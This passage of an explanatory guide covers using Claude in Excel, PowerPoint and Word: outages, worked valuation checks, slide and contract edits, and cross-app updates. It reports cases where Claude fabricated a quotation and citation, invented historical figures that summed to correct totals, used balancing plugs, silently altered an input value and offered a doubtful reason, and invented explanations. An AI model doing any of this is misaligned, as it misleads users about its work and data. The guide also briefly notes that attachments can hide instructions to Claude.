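Chats from after the update disappear from the panel while the old data is in place, because the add-in reads only one set of data at a time. A later update can switch folders again, so the user should save transcripts and Skills elsewhere as soon as the old data is back.

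According to Anthropic's help pages, the fault was still unsolved on 3 December 2026.

### The disappearance of 24 November

The other autumn fault removed the Claude add-in from Excel, Word and PowerPoint for people signed in to Office with personal Microsoft accounts. Anthropic posted the first notice, *Claude for Microsoft 365 add-in missing for some users* (2026), at 00:10 UTC on 24 November. Work and school accounts did not appear to be affected.

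*Claude problems on 24 November 2026* (2026), from the independent outage tracker IsAIDownNow, reproduces the later updates. Within an hour and a half, Anthropic had narrowed the problem to Macs and was recommending the web versions of the three apps, where Claude still worked for many people. On 25 November it traced the fault to an unnamed "upstream provider". This seems most likely to be Microsoft, since the fault depended on the type of Microsoft account. The provider applied a mitigation on 27 November, almost four days after the first notice, and Anthropic advised anyone still without Claude to add it again from Microsoft Marketplace.

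IsAIDownNow marked the incident as resolved on 30 November. Its figure of 164 hours and 37 minutes overstates how long the add-in was missing, because it includes the three days of monitoring after the mitigation. The tracker also grouped unrelated errors in two Claude models under the same incident.

Personal accounts also had trouble in late May, three weeks after general availability. On Microsoft's support forum, Salazar (2026), in *"You don't have permission to use this add-in" error*, described an Excel add-in that stopped working around 29 May and displayed a message to contact a system administrator, which a personal account doesn't have. Steyn (2026), in *Cannot Add or Activate Claude Add-in in any of the Office365 Apps*, reported a similar block, and a volunteer moderator replied that it seemed to affect add-ins in general. In *Cannot install addins*, pavanmaverick (2026) got the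 same error with every add-in, and neither signing in again nor clearing the Office cache helped.

If Claude disappears from a personal account, opening another company's add-in is a useful check before any repairs. If that add-in fails too, the fault is probably in Office or the Microsoft account, and reinstalling Claude is unlikely to help. Clearing the cache on Windows could delete the chat history.

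## Building and changing a workbook in Excel

The safest approach to an inherited workbook is to ask Claude how it works before asking for changes. Asking questions doesn't alter the file, but Claude can fill several sheets in minutes when asked for a new model, and someone then has to check them. Anthropic recommends starting from a trusted copy of the workbook before asking Claude to make extensive edits.

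### Asking how a number arises

Naming the cell in a request helps, as in one of Anthropic's samples, "Walk me through how the revenue number in cell C42 is calculated." Claude cites the cells it used, and clicking a citation takes the user to that cell.

Claude's explanation of a calculation can be wrong even when every cell it cites exists, so it is worth following the citations back to the inputs, which are the values somebody typed in. For example, Claude might explain that revenue is price times units and cite a cell for each of the three. The user can click the revenue cell, C42, to read its formula, and then click the price and units cells. If the formula also subtracts a discount that Claude left out, the explanation is wrong.

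In *Using the Claude add-in for Excel*, an article for the accountancy body ICAEW, Stirk (2026) asked Claude how a workbook calculated the interest charge in row 115. Claude traced the calculation backwards through the sheets in detail. It also wrote a clear README sheet describing the workbook's structure, assumptions and limitations. Stirk warned that such text can contain plausible but false statements, so it needs the same checking as a formula.

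A good first question about an inherited workbook is what each sheet does and what the colours mean. In Anthropic's *Understand and extend an inherited spreadsheet*, Claude finds the previous owner's colour key, which uses blue for typed inputs, black for formulas that stay on one sheet and green for formulas that draw on other sheets. It also reads the owner's cell comments and follows the same conventions when it extends the model.

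Users can't check Claude's claims about the world outside the workbook by clicking a cell. Grossman and Hsu (2026), in *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, noticed during their tests that the Haiku model had disappeared from the add-in's menu, and they asked Claude why. Claude answered with a quotation from a technology news site. They couldn't find the quotation there, and when they asked again, Claude replied that it had made up both the quotation and the citation. If Claude offers a source for a market growth rate, users should open that source before putting the rate into a forecast.

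### Tracing an error to its source

Excel shows #DIV/0! when a formula divides by zero or by an empty cell, and #REF! when a formula refers to a cell that no longer exists. Either error spreads to every formula that depends on it, so the user often notices it far from its cause. Anthropic suggests requests such as "Find the source of the #REF! error in the summary tab." The user can add "Don't change anything yet" to look at the faulty cell before Claude repairs it.

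A #REF! error needs particular care because the formula no longer contains the original cell address. When someone deletes a cell, Excel replaces every reference to it with #REF!, so Claude has to infer the missing reference from the labels and neighbouring formulas. An earlier version of the file, if there is one, will show the original formula.

After the repair, the user should read the new formula. Wrapping a formula in IFERROR, which replaces an error with a chosen value, hides the error without fixing it. If that value is zero, the total looks normal but leaves out an item.

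Circular references, in which a formula depends on its own result, are harder. For example, interest may depend on the cash balance while the cash balance depends on interest. Some modellers build these loops on purpose, so the request should state whether the loop is intentional. Stirk found that Claude sometimes failed to fix circular references in complex workbooks and in a few cases invented an explanation.

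Claude can compare two versions of a workbook, which helps when a colleague sends a new version and nobody knows what changed. In Career Principles' *Testing 4 of the Best AI Tools in Excel*, sponsored by the rival vendor Tracelight, the instructor Kenji Farre gave Claude two nearly identical files. In about two and a half minutes, Claude found the extra row, the missing values and a date column that had formulas in one file and typed dates in the other. It is also useful to compare a workbook that Claude has edited with an untouched copy.

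### Changing an assumption

An assumption is an input that somebody had to estimate, such as a growth rate. Anthropic's example of a request to change one is "Change the discount rate to 8% and update dependent calculations." In a well-built workbook, Claude changes one cell and Excel recalculates everything that depends on it. If Claude proposes to edit the results as well, the user should find out why before approving, because the edit may replace formulas with fixed numbers.

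It helps to write down two or three main results before the change. Afterwards, the user can compare them with the new results and ask Claude to list every cell it changed, with the old and new contents. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude highlights each cell it updates and adds explanatory comments, but did not mention the highlighting in its December documentation, so a cell without a highlight may still have changed.

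A user can test an assumption without replacing it by asking Claude for a separate sheet. In Anthropic's *Draft a credit memo from spreads and statements with Claude for Excel*, a lender asks for a downside case in a new tab, with revenue 10% lower, gross margin two percentage points lower and operating costs unchanged, to find out where the borrower would break its loan conditions. The new sheet should refer to the original figures instead of copying them, so that later corrections to those figures also update the downside case.

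Excel's undo command can't reverse every edit. According to Microsoft's *Excel add-ins undo capabilities*, when an add-in deletes or copies a sheet, Excel clears the undo history, so the user can't go back past that point. In Excel for Windows and Mac, renaming, moving or hiding a sheet has the same effect. A request that ends with "and rename the tab" can therefore prevent the user from undoing the edits before it.

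Asking Claude to reverse its changes is riskier than using undo, because Claude does it by making another edit and may not have a full record of what the cells contained. Lauren Pearl, a chief financial officer for start-ups, reports losing data this way in *Okay... I was wrong* (Lauren Pearl Consulting, 2026). Saving a copy of the workbook before Claude edits it avoids the problem.

### Filling a template

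Claude can fill in the inputs of a template that already has the formulas. One of Anthropic's example prompts is "Populate this LBO template with a $500M purchase price and 6x leverage." An LBO, or leveraged buyout, is the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money. Leverage of 6x means debt of six times the company's yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. If those earnings are $60m, the debt cell should show $360m, and the buyers must supply the remaining $140m, before fees.

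Afterwards, the user should check that each number is in the right cell and the right unit, and that formula cells still contain formulas. Lauren Pearl Consulting's *Why does AI suck at Excel?*, written after experiments with Copilot and Claude, reports average revenue per user in cells meant for net revenue. If a template is in millions, 500 million should be entered as 500; entering 500,000,000 would make it a million times too large.

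When the inputs come from a company's accounts, it is better to attach the accounts than to let Claude look for them. *Ranking the Best AI Tools for Financial Modeling (2026)* (Feldman, 2026), published by the training company Wall Street Prep, describes a test in which Claude and three rivals had to find Apple's results themselves and model them. Claude invented a significant part of the historical data. Many of the invented lines were only slightly wrong, and they added up to the correct subtotals. A second attempt went better but still contained bad figures.

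Career Principles attached Amazon's annual report, which is more than 90 pages long, and asked for the balance sheet. This time Claude got the numbers right, but it typed in the subtotals, so they would not update if someone corrected a line above them. These are single tests of different companies, but together they suggest a sensible request: "Use only the attached report, give the page for each figure, and calculate every subtotal with a formula." The user can then compare individual lines with the report, because the errors in Feldman's test did not show in the totals. An attachment from outside the organisation is also a security risk, because it can contain hidden instructions to Claude.

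### Building a new model

Claude tends to build what the request literally asks for. Stirk found that "create a financial model" usually produced a simple income statement, while asking for a three-statement model gave a much better start. A three-statement model links the income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement, so that a change in one carries through to the others. Stirk also got better results by naming good practices in the request, such as keeping inputs, calculations and outputs separate and adding a check that the balance sheet balances. Discussing the business with Claude in an ordinary chat first can also help, because Claude can then summarize the discussion as a request to paste into the add-in.

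Grossman and Hsu had the best results. They gave Claude five business problems from teaching and research, each in a document containing all the data. They compared the models with solutions they already trusted, then changed some inputs and compared them again. All five models were correct. The longest problem, about a power company, had 87 values in its exhibits and 14 more in the text. Claude built six sheets for it, converted the units correctly and filled in supplier details that the original tables gave only once.

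In the power company case, however, Claude also changed one of the data values. The change affected only the sixth significant digit of the result, too little to matter commercially. Claude said, when asked, that the change made the calculation more stable, but Grossman, who specialises in this kind of mathematics, didn't believe it. Users can find such changes by comparing each value in the input sheet with the source document.

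Claude did less well in Feldman's test on Apple's accounts. It took about 15 minutes, against the one or two hours Feldman thought a decent analyst would need, and it asked useful questions first. But it often typed in values it should have calculated, and like the other three tools it used plugs, which are figures chosen to make the balance sheet balance. A model with a plug passes the balance check automatically, so it is better to check that the closing cash on the cash flow statement feeds the cash line on the balance sheet, and that debt and interest move together. None of the four tools calculated interest from the forecast debt and cash.

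The difference between the two tests probably has a lot to do with the data. Grossman and Hsu supplied all of it, while Claude had to find Apple's figures. Supplying the data isn't always enough, though. In *Putting AI to the Test* (2026), Ankura gave five tools requests of over 500 words about a fictional retail group. All five produced a complete-looking model in seven to ten minutes, but none was ready for use. Ankura allowed no follow-up requests, which made the test harsher than everyday work.

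### A valuation worked through

A small valuation makes the checking easier to follow. A company will produce $100m of cash in year 1, and that amount will grow 5% a year until year 5 and 2% a year forever after. The aim is to calculate what all this cash is worth today.

Money that arrives later is worth less now, and the discount rate is the yearly rate used to calculate how much less. At 10%, the $105m due in year 2 has a present value of 105 ÷ 1.10², or $86.8m. The model can't list every future year, so it combines the years after year 5 into one figure, the terminal value. This is the year 6 cash flow divided by the discount rate minus the long-term growth rate, and the formula works only if the discount rate is higher.

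A suitable request is "Build a five-year discounted cash flow valuation with a terminal value. Put the four assumptions in labelled cells at the top and make every formula refer to them." Claude might lay out the sheet as follows, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Cell | Contents | Value or formula |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Cash flow in year 1 | 100 |
| B2 | Growth to year 5 | 5% |
| B3 | Growth after year 5 | 2% |
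| B4 | Discount rate | 10% |
| B6 to F6 | Year | 1 to 5 |
| B7 | Cash flow, year 1 | =B1 |
| C7 to F7 | Cash flow, years 2 to 5 | =B7*(1+$B$2), copied to the right |
| B8 to F8 | Present value of each year | =B7/(1+$B$4)^B6, copied to the right |
| B10 | Terminal value at the end of year 5 | =F7*(1+B3)/(B4-B3) |
| B11 | Present value of the terminal value | =B10/(1+B4)^F6 |
| B12 | Total value | =SUM(B8:F8)+B11 |

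The dollar signs keep a reference fixed when Excel copies the formula across. With these formulas, the first five years come out like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | 100.0 | 105.0 | 110.3 | 115.8 | 121.6 | |
| Present value at 10% | 90.9 | 86.8 | 82.8 | 79.1 | 75.5 | 415.1 |
| Present value at 8% | 92.6 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 85.1 | 82.7 | 437.9 |

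Cash flow in year 6 is 121.55 × 1.02, or 123.98. At a 10% discount rate, the terminal value is 123.98 ÷ 0.08 = 1,549.8. Dividing by 1.10⁵ gives a present value of 962.3. Adding the present value of the first five years' cash flows gives a total of about $1,377m, of which 70% comes from the terminal value.

Now the user changes B4 to 8%. The terminal value rises to 123.98 ÷ 0.06 = 2,066.4, which is worth 1,406.3 today. With the 437.9 from the first five years, the company is worth about $1,844m.

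### When the terminal value contains a typed 10%

Suppose B10 instead contains =F7*(1+B3)/(10%-B3). Either a person or Claude typed the discount rate into the formula instead of a reference to B4. Modellers call this hardcoding. The glossary of *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial spreadsheets, accepts typed inputs if the modeller marks them as inputs, but treats a number typed into a formula as an error because the formula won't update when the input changes.

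While B4 is 10%, the sheet shows the correct $1,377m, and a user who checks only that figure will find nothing wrong. When B4 changes to 8%, the sheet discounts the first five years and the terminal value at the new rate, but B10 stays at 1,549.8. Its present value becomes 1,549.8 ÷ 1.08⁵ = 1,054.7, and the total becomes 437.9 + 1,054.7, or about $1,493m.

The correct figure is $1,844m, so the sheet undervalues the company by $352m, or 19%. Excel shows no error, and the sheet's figure looks plausible because the value rose, as it should when the discount rate falls.

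Anthropic's sample request for this problem is "Find any hardcoded values that should be formulas." A longer version leaves Claude less to decide: "List every formula in this workbook that contains a typed number, including percentages and decimals. Give the cell, the formula and the input it should refer to. Ignore the 1 in expressions such as (1+B3). Don't change anything." For this sheet, Claude should list B10, which contains a typed 10%, and give B4 as the input it should refer to.

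Two users' experiences support asking in this much detail. Career Principles planted several errors in a model, including the formula =G4*8%, and Claude found them all in about two minutes, though it reported them in a long, dense list. When Stirk asked Claude to find hard-coded values in another workbook, it reported only one, used to convert a yearly interest rate to a monthly one, and Stirk agreed that it was acceptable. Stirk argued that Claude decides for itself which exceptions are acceptable unless the request specifies them.

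The user can confirm the error by recalculating the terminal value. At 8%, it should be 121.55 × 1.02 ÷ (0.08 − 0.02), or about 2,066. B10 shows 1,550, which equals 121.55 × 1.02 ÷ (0.10 − 0.02), so the formula is still using 10%.

Replacing the 10% in B10 with a reference to B4 fixes the error. The total should then be $1,844m at 8% and return to $1,377m at 10%. You can test any model this way by changing each main input in turn and checking that every result that should change does. People make this kind of mistake too. *Kale* (2026), a paper on a safer spreadsheet design, cites studies in which users made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells.

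### Data tables, macros and other limits

As of December 2026, Anthropic lists data tables, macros and VBA operations as unsupported in the Excel add-in.

A data table is an Excel feature that recalculates a model for a range of inputs. For the valuation above, it could show values of $1,844m, $1,577m and $1,377m at discount rates of 8%, 9% and 10%. Claude can still produce a table like this, but by another method. Grossman and Hsu found that it put the whole model into one long formula and copied that formula down the rows. The results were accurate in their tests.

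The disadvantage is that the long formulas can become outdated when the model changes. If the user adds a sixth forecast year, the main valuation includes it, but the long formulas still calculate the five-year version. Someone who expects to keep changing the model is better off setting up a real data table by hand, using What-If Analysis on the Data tab. Claude's version is quicker for a table that only needs to be correct for the current model.

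Macros are routines written in VBA, Excel's programming language. In June, Anthropic listed .xlsm, the format for workbooks with macros, as supported, so Claude can presumably edit the cells of such a workbook without touching its code. If Claude inserts a row above cell D12, a macro that writes to D12 will keep writing there, even though the original cell has moved to D13. Outside the add-in, Claude can write VBA for the user to paste in. One of Grossman's students got working code this way from the free version of Claude, and it also ran on Grossman's laptop.

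Claude also can't operate Solver, the Excel tool that finds the best values for a set of decisions, such as how much to buy from each supplier. In two of Grossman and Hsu's problems, Claude recognised that Solver would suit the task, found the best answer with its own Python code and explained how to enter the problem in Solver. The user can then run Solver to check Claude's answer.

Older guides list limits that no longer apply. Early in 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Excel* still listed conditional formatting and data validation as unsupported. Data validation restricts what people can enter in a cell, for example with a dropdown list. According to Anthropic's *Advancing finance with Claude Opus 4.6*, the February update added both, along with sorting and filtering. Claude doesn't always use supported features properly. In April, Career Principles asked for pivot tables of World Cup results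 with slicers, which are clickable filters. Claude left out the slicers, and its "top 10" table contained every team, unsorted.

### Users' verdicts and the models they used

Pearl's two accounts of the add-in, written about a week apart, show how quickly a verdict can go out of date. In the first, she found bloated formulas, formulas that were inconsistent along the same row, results typed in rather than calculated, and formulas that gave the right number by luck. After Anthropic released Opus 4.7, she tried again and found the formulas reasonable and consistent. The add-in also built a dashboard from a screenshot and took the right figures from the model. She still found the changes hard to follow, and checking them took longer than checking her own work would have.

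After two months of use, Berezovsky (2026) was more sceptical in *Claude for Excel*, and also complained of overcomplicated formulas and uneven results on multi-step requests. On Microsoft's forum, a user called 122733 (2026) asked about cleaning messy data in *Limitations of Microsoft 365 Copilot for Excel workflows?*. Another user, grant_jenkins, replied on 7 April that Claude for Excel was much better than Copilot for complex data in several files, but gave no test results.

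| Source | Date | Claude model | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirk | 9 January 2026 | Probably Opus 4.5 | A keen junior assistant that needs supervision |
| Feldman | February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Close second of four tools, below a weak analyst |
| Berezovsky | 15 April 2026 | Not named | Powerful, but not to be trusted blindly with a model |
| Pearl, first account | Spring 2026, before Opus 4.7 | Not named | Powerful but untrustworthy |
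| Pearl, second account | Spring 2026, just after Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | Useful to someone who knows Excel well |
| Career Principles | April 2026 | Not named | Third of four tools, mainly because it was slow |
| Ankura | Spring 2026 | Not named | Good structure, formulas need rework |
| Grossman and Hsu | Tests in spring 2026 | Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | Fit for professional use after careful checking |

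Stirk doesn't name a model, but Anthropic's early help page lists Opus 4.5 as the only one available in the add-in. The month for Feldman's test comes from *#1 Excel AI Agent* (Christie, 2026), a 22 February post by the winning vendor, Shortcut, that describes the ranking as just published.

Results depended on the Claude model even within Grossman and Hsu's tests, where Haiku sometimes built spreadsheet models with glaring errors and Opus built the most sophisticated ones. All of these accounts predate the current Claude models, which reach about 76% on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026). Complaints about clumsy formulas may therefore be out of date, but data tables and macros are still missing. Feldman's advice to use a spreadsheet model you already understand for a first trial still applies, because you can then tell when Claude gets something wrong.

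## Making slides and documents and carrying figures between apps

A finished valuation usually goes onto a slide and into a memo. Outdated or wrong figures are harder to find there than in the workbook because they are typed numbers with no formulas behind them. PowerPoint and Word also have their own systems for formatting and revisions, and Claude works better when the user sets these up first.

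### Load the template before asking for slides

Every PowerPoint presentation has at least one slide master, which sets the fonts, colours and background for the deck. Each master has several layouts, such as a title slide or a heading with one column of text. According to Microsoft's *What is a slide layout?*, a layout contains placeholders, the dotted boxes that hold titles, text, tables, charts and pictures.

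Claude builds new slides from the open deck's master and layouts, so Anthropic advises applying the template before asking for content. If you apply it afterwards, text in placeholders takes on the new look, but loose text boxes and colours set by hand often don't, which leaves more to repair. If you change a layout later, new slides follow it but existing slides need it reapplied, according to Microsoft guidance quoted by Queens College.

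The user may also want to check whether the deck has more than one slide master. Microsoft's *What is a slide master in PowerPoint?* notes that each additional theme brings its own master and layouts. If someone has pasted in slides from another company's deck, Claude may have two sets of layouts to choose from. The user can delete the unwanted master or name the right layout in the request.

### Building a section, editing a slide and making a chart

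One of Anthropic's sample requests is "Create a market sizing section, 3 slides covering TAM, SAM, SOM with supporting visuals." The abbreviations stand for the total market, the part of it a company could serve and the part it can realistically win. The request contains no figures, so Claude has to find or estimate them. It is safer to include them in the request: "Add three slides after slide 4, using the Title and Content layout. Show a total market of $2.4bn, a serviceable market of $600m and a realistic share of $45m, one per slide. Use no other figures."

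SlideModel's *Claude for PowerPoint* describes one test with a template and one without. In the first, Claude filled in a management report template for a fictional electronics company. SlideModel supplied the data and told Claude to keep the existing layouts and colours. The deck needed small fixes to font sizes, colours and shape positions. In the second test, Claude built 15 slides from a blank deck, following a very detailed description. It added geometric shapes with no clear purpose, and some slides had cramped charts, unreadable legends or misplaced tables, even after Claude had checked its own work. When SlideModel asked for corrections, the add-in returned a "High demand" error.

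The results support starting from a template, although the second job was also more ambitious and SlideModel sells a rival product built on templates. Plus AI, another rival vendor, had trouble even with a template during the spring beta. Claude didn't apply the template throughout new presentations, and slides it added to an existing deck didn't match the others. Newer models may do better, but it is still worth comparing every new slide with an old one.

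To change one slide, the user selects it and describes the edit, for example "Simplify the text on this slide." Simplifying can remove an important qualification, so it helps to say what must stay, such as the three figures and the source line. Duplicating the slide first lets the user compare the two versions. A request such as "Restructure the storyline across slides 4 to 7" affects four slides, so it is better to ask for the proposed order before Claude moves anything.

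Claude can also turn a table or list of figures into a native PowerPoint chart with its own data sheet, rather than a picture. To check the chart, the user right-clicks it, selects Edit Data and compares the values with the source.

A chart can match the request exactly and still be wrong if the request contains errors. In its request for the 15-slide deck, SlideModel listed uptimes of 99.87% and 99.76% for two computer systems, set the required level at 99.90%, and told Claude to mark both systems as meeting it. SlideModel also put spending at 97.7% of budget, though the amounts for the budget chart add up to $4.22m spent against a budget of $4.20m. Before requesting a chart, it is worth asking Claude, "Do any of the figures in this request contradict each other?"

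### How faults show on a slide

| What the user sees | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Text runs past its box, or is much smaller than on other slides | Too much text for the placeholder | Cut words or split the slide |
| Text is missing from Outline View and doesn't respond to the Reset button | Claude used a loose text box instead of a placeholder | Ask Claude to move the text into the layout's placeholder |
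| A colour or font differs slightly from neighbouring slides | Claude set it by hand | Choose the theme's colour or font |
| A chart label has the new figure but the bar hasn't moved | Someone changed the label and not the data | Correct the chart's data sheet |
| A tall bar stops at the top of the chart | The axis has a fixed maximum | Set the axis to automatic |
| The heading describes a fall but the chart rises | The text is older than the data | Rewrite the heading |

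Anthropic's starter Skill for reviewing banking decks can find many of the conflicts between numbers. According to its instructions, *IB Deck Checker*, Claude reads every slide, recognises that $500M and $500,000,000 are the same amount, and reports any measure whose value differs between slides. Claude also compares statements with the charts that should support them. The Skill only reports problems, so the user decides what to change. Because it follows investment banking conventions, it flags contractions and casual phrases that may be fine elsewhere.

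The instructions also call for a visual check, because extracted text doesn't show overlaps, overflow or poor contrast. It isn't clear that Claude can see a finished slide in the add-in, so users should page through the deck in Slide Show view. Anthropic advises users not to send clients a final deck that nobody has reviewed, or rely on Claude instead of their own judgment about design and narrative.

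### Revising a document in Word

In tracked changes mode, Word shows Claude's edits as deletions and insertions, which the user can accept or reject individually on the Review tab. *Claude for Word for Legal Professionals* (Pajkovic, 2026) described all of Claude's proposed changes as appearing this way, but Anthropic describes tracked changes as a mode that the user turns on. So it is worth checking that the mode is on before Claude's first edit, especially in a document that someone else will review.

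The Rundown University's *Redline Any Contract With Claude and Microsoft Word* shows how Claude reviews a contract and marks proposed changes, which is called redlining. Claude may first ask which party the user represents, which affects what it counts as a problem. It then lists issues on cards in the panel, each with a suggested edit and the reason for it. "Apply all" puts the edits into the document as tracked changes, which the user must still accept or reject in Word.

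The guide warns that Claude sometimes can't redline a document that contains bookmarks, and suggests removing the bookmarks or asking for the edits in the chat. Asking in the chat is safer for a contract, because Word's cross-references often depend on bookmarks. Deleting a bookmark can turn "see section 8" into an error message the next time Word updates its references.

For a small change, the user can select a passage and ask Claude to edit only that. The new text matches the surrounding style and numbering. Editing only the selection protects the rest of the document but leaves the same term or figure unchanged everywhere else. The user can then ask Claude to find the other places that may need changing: "Find every other passage this change affects. Don't edit them."

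Claude can also work through comment threads, editing the text each comment refers to and posting a reply that describes the edit. The reviewer should read the edited text as well, because the reply may not describe it accurately. If a comment asks a question, such as "Do we have a source for this?", Claude could delete or soften the claim when the colleague only wanted the source. A request such as "Answer questions in the thread, and edit only where the comment asks for a change" avoids this.

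When the other side returns a contract, Claude can summarise its tracked changes and group them by severity. The user should say which changes matter most, since a longer payment period may be harmless to one company and serious to another. Claude's summary can miss anything the other side changed with tracking off. Word's Compare command finds those changes by comparing the returned file with the version the user last sent. The user can then ask Claude to summarise the comparison.

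Claude can also fill in a Word template, using the template's heading styles and entering figures in existing tables without changing the column widths. One of Anthropic's example prompts is "Draft the Key Risks section with four risks in the template's style." Searching afterwards for square brackets and the previous client's name will find much of the sample text that Claude left behind.

Two early tests found faults in Claude's tracked edits. Clear Guidance Partners' *Claude for Law Firms* reported in April that Claude tended to replace whole blocks of text when only a few words needed changing. The consultancy recommended telling Claude to change only the necessary words and saving that instruction as a Skill. In LLRX's *I Tested Claude for Word on Some Classic Litigator Tasks*, Claude sometimes lost italics and small caps when it replaced formatted text.

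LLRX had good results with checking documents. With a legal motion and its supporting declaration open side by side, Claude found that the motion cited an exhibit number no longer in the declaration. It also built a table of authorities, the list of sources a legal brief cites, in about ten minutes. Claude then wrote a Skill from that work and repeated the job in under five minutes. Both tests used the beta, so the formatting faults may be less common now.

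### Changing a liability cap

Suppose a customer pays a software supplier $20,000 a month under a three-year contract. Section 4.2 reads: "The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement will not exceed the fees the Customer paid in the six months before the claim arose." The parties have agreed to raise the cap to 12 months of fees and make it mutual, so it protects both.

A suitable request is "In section 4.2, change six months to 12 and make the cap apply to both parties. Use tracked changes and replace only the words that have to change." Claude should make two small revisions, changing "The Supplier's" to "Each party's" and "six" to "12". If it replaces the whole sentence, the other side has to compare the two versions word by word and may miss a change that nobody agreed to.

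After a full year of payments, the cap rises from $120,000 to $240,000. The revised sentence is short, but three points in it need attention:

- **Whose fees count:** The sentence must still refer to the fees the Customer paid. If Claude changes this to "the fees that party paid", the supplier's cap becomes zero, because the supplier pays no fees.
- **The first year:** A claim in month four, after three payments, has a cap of only $60,000. If the parties want a full year's fees from the start, the clause has to say so.
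- **Unpaid fees:** If the customer stops paying after one year, $480,000 of the contract price remains. The customer could now argue that the mutual cap limits what it owes to $240,000 or less. The parties may want an exception for fees due.

The change also affects other parts of the contract, which the reviewer has to check even if Claude edited section 4.2 perfectly.

| Part of the contract | What to check |
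|---|---|
| Definitions | Whether "fees" includes tax, expenses and set-up charges, and whether a separate definition of the cap still says six months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Whether exceptions for matters such as fraud or breach of confidence still name only the supplier |
| Indemnities | Whether a promise to cover the other party's losses falls under the cap, and whether both parties make one |
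| Excluded losses | Whether a ban on claims for lost profits still protects only the supplier |
| Higher caps | Whether another clause uses a multiple of section 4.2; a data-breach cap of twice that amount would rise from $240,000 to $480,000 with no edit |
| Service credits | Whether refunds for poor service count towards the cap |
| Insurance | Whether each party's cover is enough for its new liability |
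| Schedules and order forms | Whether they repeat the old cap, and which document prevails if they conflict |
| Cross-references | Whether they still point to the right section |

Claude can help find these passages because it searches by theme as well as by exact word, and it links each result to its place in the document. The reviewer could ask, "List every provision that limits, excludes or increases either party's liability, refers to section 4.2 or mentions six months. Don't change anything." The reviewer should also search for "six" and "6" in Word, since that doesn't depend on Claude recognising the theme. If the order form is a separate file, the reviewer has to open or attach it.

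Claude can't determine whether the new cap is a good deal. Anthropic advises against using the add-in to replace legal judgment, or sending its work to the other side without human review. The user also has to accept or reject every tracked change before sending a clean copy. Microsoft's *Track changes in Word* warns that hiding tracked changes doesn't remove them, so the recipient could still see the six-month cap and any abandoned drafts.

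### Turning on cross-app mode

To carry figures between apps in one conversation, the user needs cross-app mode. Anthropic's *Work across M365 apps* requires a paid plan and a Claude account, not a third-party platform. The setup has four steps:

1. On a Team or Enterprise plan, an organisation owner opens Organization settings, then Office agents, and turns on "Let Claude work across apps".
2. The user installs the add-ins and opens each one at least once. Anthropic lists all four as requirements.
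3. The user opens Settings in each add-in and checks that "Let Claude work across files" is on.
4. The user opens the files and starts Claude in each app. The panel then shows which other apps are connected.

The setting in step 3 is on by default for Pro and Max and off for Team and Enterprise. According to Anthropic's *Work across Excel, PowerPoint, and Word*, a help article from April, members of an organisation can't turn it on until the owner has completed step 1. The setting also applies separately to each device, so someone who turns it on at the office has to turn it on again on their laptop.

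Claude can't create, open, close or switch files in this mode. In Outlook, it can use only the email or event that is open. Going by the documentation, a user who wants Claude to build a model from a Word brief should open a blank workbook first, although Anthropic's product page says Claude "opens Excel" to do this. It also helps to close old versions and name the files in the request, because Claude could update the wrong deck if two copies are open.

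Skills also work across apps. If a team has one Skill with its rules for Excel models and another with its rules for slides, Claude applies each in the appropriate app.

### Whether figures update automatically

Anthropic's May announcement said that after you change an assumption in Excel, "the chart in PowerPoint and the number in your Word memo automatically update". It then advised keeping the files open side by side. In November, the product page similarly said, "Change one thing, and every open file catches up."

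According to the documentation, the files must be open, with the add-in running and cross-app mode on in each app. Claude works on the files one at a time, so a change in Excel doesn't reach the slide and the memo at the same moment. If a change hasn't appeared, Anthropic advises waiting for Claude to finish, then checking the file and perhaps asking Claude to reread it.

The announcement is accurate if "automatically" means that Claude can update all three files after one request, without the user copying anything, but it would mislead readers who take it to mean a permanent link. The documentation describes Claude coordinating files when a user describes a task, and doesn't mention any feature that monitors a workbook for changes. If someone types 8% into a cell and doesn't ask Claude to update the other files, the slide and memo will probably keep the old figures. A user can test this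 on copies of the files by changing an input, waiting a minute and checking the slide.

Because Claude edits the files in sequence, an update can also stop halfway. If an error or a usage limit interrupts Claude after it has edited the deck, the deck will have the new valuation while the memo still has the old one. The user should check every file, even if the first one looks right.

### Following $1,377m into a slide and a memo

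In the earlier valuation, lowering the discount rate from 10% to 8% raised the company's value from $1,377m to $1,844m. Suppose a deck and a memo already contain the $1,377m figure and compare it with a buyer's offer of $1,500m.

*Deck Refresh*, Anthropic's Skill for updating the numbers in a presentation, has a good procedure for this. Claude first confirms which new figure replaces which old one. It then reads every slide and lists each place where the old figure appears, in any form. The user approves the list before Claude edits anything, and afterwards Claude reports what it changed and what it left alone. The Skill covers presentations only, but a user can ask for the same steps in both files:

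"Reread cells B4 and B12 in the valuation workbook. In the open deck and memo, list every place that gives the old value of $1,377m, the old 10% discount rate or anything calculated from them. Include rounded figures, charts, footnotes and speaker notes. Show me the old and new text before you change anything, and flag any sentence that is no longer true."

The list should include at least the following, if the files contain them.

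| Where the old valuation can survive | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| Slide titles, body text and speaker notes | $1,377m | $1,844m |
| Rounded figures in either file | About $1.4bn | About $1.8bn |
| Tables in millions of dollars | 1,377 | 1,844 |
| Chart data for the first five years and the terminal value | 415 and 962 | 438 and 1,406 |
| Typed chart labels and pictures of charts | 1,377 | 1,844 |
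| A fixed chart axis | Ends at 1,500 | Must extend past 1,844 |
| Footnotes, source lines and the memo's appendix | 10% discount rate | 8% discount rate |
| The terminal value's share of the total | 70% | 76% |
| The value as a multiple of year 1 cash flow | 13.8 | 18.4 |
| The offer compared with the valuation | 9% above | 19% below |

A search for "1,377" finds only some of these, because the percentages and the multiple are separate numbers that someone calculated from the valuation and typed in. Claude's instructions in Deck Refresh are to flag such figures and leave them alone unless the user wants them recalculated, so approving only the obvious replacements leaves the deck partly out of date.

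The last row is the most important because the conclusion reverses. The memo could call the offer generous and recommend accepting it at the old valuation, but the offer is $344m below the new one. If Claude changes only the numbers, the memo might read "The offer of $1,500m exceeds our valuation of $1,844m." Someone has to decide whether 8% is a reasonable discount rate and then reconsider the recommendation.

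Some copies of the old figure survive even after a careful update:

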